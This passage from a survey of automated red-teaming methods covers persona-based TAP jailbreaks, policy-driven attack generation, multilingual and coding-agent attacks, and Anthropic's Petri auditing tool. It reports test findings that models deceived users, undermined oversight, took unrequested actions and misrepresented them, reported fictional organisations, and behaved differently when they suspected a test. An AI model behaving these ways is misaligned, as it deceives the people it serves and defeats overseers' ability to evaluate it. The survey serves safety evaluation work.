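*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* keeps TAP's search but changes the attacker. One model invents six characters, such as a student or a doctor, and another model rewrites the goal to suit each one. Each character gets two of the strategies and runs its own TAP search, and all six searches stop when one succeeds. For the shop, one attacker might be a lawyer who argues about the wording of the policy, and another might be a student who can't afford a new kettle.

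The target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the goals were the same 50 from AdvBench that Mehrotra and colleagues used for TAP. The table lists the results for plain TAP first, then for TAP with characters.

| Attacker model | Success rate | Successful prompts per goal | Queries per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 57.7% → 97.3% | 0.72 → 2.98 | 56 → 90 |
| Granite 3.3-8B | 88.7% → 98.7% | 1.05 → 1.98 | 37 → 169 |
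| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% → 98.0% | 0.43 → 2.41 | 69 → 136 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% → 100% | 1.24 → 4.18 | 30 → 88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% → 99.3% | 0.79 → 2.49 | 53 → 99 |

When Llama was the attacker and played different characters, it produced about 3.3 successful prompts per 100 queries, compared with 1.3 using plain TAP. Granite 3.3 produced only 1.2 when playing characters, compared with 2.8 using plain TAP. Granite is the smaller model, and it evidently wrote much the same prompts whichever character it played.

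Giving TAP the strategies without the characters raised Llama's success rate by 34.7 percentage points, apparently within a single search. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better instructions, although six searches also have more chances to succeed than one. Adding characters without strategies mainly increased the number of successful prompts, by 1.42 per goal.

The paper also measured how similar the prompts for each goal were. Their average similarity in meaning was between 0.62 and 0.67, where 1 means their embeddings point in the same direction. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, was between 0.02 and 0.08, so the wording varied widely. Discarding prompts with a similarity above 0.75 reduced Llama's queries from 90 to 62 per goal and its success rate from 97.3% to 94.6%, and left fewer successful prompts.

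GPT-OSS-120B was both the target and the judge, and its verdicts agreed with one human's at a kappa of 0.65. A model that fails to detect that a reply is harmful while writing it may also fail to do so when judging it.

### Starting from a policy instead of a list of requests

In Jailbreak-Zero, Hu and colleagues replace the list of specific requests with descriptions of the 14 categories of harm in Llama Guard's policy. The attacker gets only a category's description and chooses the requests itself. The shop could likewise give its attacker the full refund policy and ask for messages that might make the chatbot break any part of it.

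The method has no tree. The attacker, Gemma 3-27B, writes 20,000 prompts per policy in one step, and the target answers each five times. A prompt counts as a success only if Llama Guard judges all five replies unsafe. An optional second stage trains the attacker on the successes and failures. Hu and colleagues report three measures besides the success rate:

- Coverage is the share of policies on which more than 10% of the prompts succeed.
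- Diversity is the average number of topics among 1,000 successful prompts per policy, which a program counts by grouping prompts with similar meanings.
- Fidelity compares the prompts with real users' messages. A small model trained on real messages calculates the perplexity of each text, a measure of how unexpected its words are. Fidelity is the perplexity of real messages divided by that of the generated prompts, so a value near 1 means that the prompts are about as predictable as real messages.

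The table shows the results against Llama 3.1-8B.

| Attacker | Policies covered, out of 14 | Average success rate | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid earlier topics | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained on a random set of successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on a varied set of successes | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
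| Trained on varied and realistic successes | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Ordinary training more than doubled the success rate but made the attacker return to the same topics. Removing near-duplicates from its training examples almost doubled the number of topics it covered and lowered its success rate by less than four percentage points. This would look like a worse result in a paper that reports only the success rate.

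Hu and colleagues trained the attacker only on the nine policies it had already covered. It still learned to break four of the other five, where it had seen no successes. After two rounds of safety training for the target, with the attacker retrained each time, the attacker's success rate fell only from 48.4% to 39.4%.

An uncovered policy isn't necessarily safe. A policy with 1,800 successful prompts out of 20,000 (9%) still counts as uncovered, and a failure that appears in only four of five replies doesn't count.

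Counting topics is also a poor way to count faults. Complaints about kettles, toasters and lamps are three topics, but the chatbot may give in to all of them for the same reason. Self-BLEU has a similar problem, as the scores for DialTree's practice conversations showed. To count faults, the shop would have to fix one fault and see which other messages stop working.

### False answers, unsafe code and other languages

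Harmful replies to a single user are only one kind of failure. Debate can expose answers that become unsafe after a model reads another model's argument, and some tests check for failures that don't involve a harmful request.

Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, tested whether models stay faithful to a given text. Eight attacker models wrote questions about 500 short passages, and two Llama 3.1 models answered them. Some questions contained a false premise. For example, if a shop's chatbot is given a text that sets a 30-day refund period for kettles, a customer might ask, "Since kettles have a 60-day refund period, when does mine end?" A faithful chatbot would reply that the period is 30 days.

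Questions with a false premise led to unfaithful answers 7.6% of the time for the smaller Llama and 7.9% for the larger one, compared with 3.9% and 3.4% for difficult questions without a false premise. These are shares of all attempts, so they aren't comparable with an ASR. The attackers never saw the answers, because the researchers didn't want feedback to inflate the success rate. The results therefore reflect single, unguided questions, and an adaptive search might find more failures.

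The weakest part of the evidence is the jury of three models that decided by majority vote which answers were unfaithful. Individual judges varied widely, flagging from 0.15% to 18.7% of the larger Llama's answers. Even when every member of a jury called an answer unfaithful, GPT-4o, the reference judge, agreed only 52% of the time. The reported accuracy of up to 95% is not strong evidence that the juries were reliable, because a jury that called every answer faithful would also be right about 95% of the time.

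A coding agent can give a harmless-looking reply while taking a harmful action. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that can choose among several existing attack tools and rewrite code so that it does the same thing in another way. The attacker records its successful attacks and looks up the most similar ones before starting a new case, favouring short attacks.

For 810 of its cases, a script then checks what happened when the agent ran its code in an isolated test environment. This catches an agent that carries out a harmful action without mentioning it, and avoids counting code that looks dangerous but doesn't work. The same approach would suit a shop whose chatbot can issue payments, because a judge that reads only the conversation could miss a refund the chatbot paid without mentioning it.

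The researchers report that the system found weaknesses that other methods missed, including some in the commercial coding assistants Cursor and Codeium. However, its cases come from existing lists of risky tasks, so it finds new ways to cause known kinds of harm.

Most tests also have a gap in the languages they cover. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in five-turn conversations in seven languages. The attacker wrote in English, and a translation program translated its messages into the test language and the replies back into English. The attacker started with a category of harm and an opening message, and could then take the conversation in any direction within that category.

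| Language | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| English | 40.9% |
| Spanish | 44.7% |
| French | 48.5% |
| German | 53.0% |
| Arabic | 59.0% |
| Hindi | 65.8% |
| Japanese | 71.1% |

The paper gives an average of 68.5% for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, but that figure covers only Hindi and Japanese. Including Arabic lowers it to 65.3%, which is still a large gap from English. Llama 3.1-8B had the lowest failure rate of the six models in English, at 27.0%, but failed in 65.4% of the Japanese conversations. Its developer doesn't officially support Japanese, though the model will answer in it. A shop that tests its chatbot only in English could easily miss failures that its Japanese customers would find.

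Alotaibi and colleagues also found more failures in Arabic than in English (15.4% versus 5.6% on average). But they used different passages and partly different models for the two languages, and didn't test whether the gap was statistically significant.

### Auditing agents that can rewind a conversation

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool of the same name that tests a target model in many invented situations. A person writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. Another language model, the auditor, then invents the details, plays the people involved and simulates any software the target tries to use. A judge reads the finished conversation and scores it on 36 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving the user or trying to avoid being shut down.

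The auditor can also go back to an earlier turn and try another message. This creates branches, as in Tempest, but the auditor decides when to go back instead of following a rule based on scores. Early versions rarely went back. After a refusal, they repeated much the same request or applied more pressure, and the target usually kept refusing. Anthropic changed the auditor's instructions to encourage it to go back sooner.

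A judge with 36 scales can catch failures that nobody asked it to find. Suppose the shop's seed instruction describes a customer who wants a late refund. The chatbot might correctly refuse the refund but claim to have emailed a manager when it hasn't. TAP's judge would score this as a refusal and the search would continue, but Petri's judge could flag the lie.

People still largely decide what Petri tests. Anthropic found that detailed seed instructions worked best, and that current models weren't very good at inventing test ideas from scratch, though they could turn one good instruction into many variants.

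The first release included 111 seed instructions and results for 14 models. Five auditors produced 555 conversations with each target, and five judges scored every conversation, giving 2,775 sets of scores per target. The tests found models that deceived users, undermined human oversight and helped with misuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest overall.

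Some models also tried to report the fictional organisations they worked for, even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. They seemed to do this partly because the story resembled one about wrongdoing. Testing models with a list of harmful requests would be unlikely to reveal this fault.

Petri's scores don't measure how often a model misbehaves in real use. They average over many situations, most of which aren't designed to provoke the behaviour in question, so Anthropic recommends using them only to compare models.

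The best evidence on rewinding comes from Dou and Yang's system, which is built on Petri and has a supervising agent that can delete failed exchanges. Of the 47 goals on which only the supervised version succeeded, 34 involved illegal activities, chemical and biological harm, or cybercrime. Dou and Yang suggest that rewinding matters most when an early refusal makes the target more cautious for the rest of the conversation. The original version did better on misinformation (85.3% compared with 76.5%).

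When the target had simulated software tools, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 76.0% to 55.5%, while ActorAttack's rose from 51.0% to 56.0%. Although ActorAttack's overall rate changed little, its outcome changed on 74 of the 200 goals, with 42 new successes and 32 lost ones. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but they suggest that a test without tools is a poor guide to which failures an agent with tools will have.

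### How AI developers use these agents

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. The new instructions cover situations such as several AI agents secretly working together and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the newer models. Grok 4 stood out for taking major actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

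Petri's third version followed in May 2026, when Anthropic also handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri 3.0 separates the auditor from the target so that testers can change either one. It also works with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. A later update, 3.0.3, lets testers add their own instructions for the judge, according to Meridian Labs' change log.

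According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

OpenAI also combines fixed tests with adaptive ones. *How we measure alignment* lists its three approaches: fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. The fixed tests in the GPT-6.2 system cards, which report the model's safety results, cover known problems such as bypassing restrictions, hiding obstacles from users and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI uses these tests to check whether a known problem has returned in a new model. They can't reveal a problem nobody has written a test for, which is one reason to add agents that look for new problems.

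### Targets that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that the target behaves in the test as it would in real use. A capable model may behave differently if it detects an implausible customer story or inconsistent answers from a simulated database.

Petri 2.0 tries to make this less likely. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the target and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the older seed instructions to include more specific names, places and background. On Claude models, the two changes together led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often the target said it was being tested. The drop was 37.2% with the classifier alone and 21.7% with the new instructions alone.

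A model can also suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning, and Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much the changes help in such cases. To make tests more realistic, the new instructions placed opportunities for misbehaviour later and among more routine material, where they were less obvious. Some targets then missed these opportunities, so a lower score for taking unrequested action didn't necessarily mean that a model had become safer. Petri 3.0 offers an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use.

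Recent results from OpenAI suggest that models can behave worse when they suspect a test. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the models' beliefs about what a test was measuring partly explain the difference. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better tended to behave better in real use.

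Test recognition can therefore hide failures or create them. A chatbot that suspects a test might refuse every late refund, or it might promise one because it assumes no real money is involved. An adaptive search could make the second problem worse because it keeps whatever scores well. If unrealistic stories produce more promised refunds, the search will favour them, and the shop will spend its time on failures that real customers would rarely cause.
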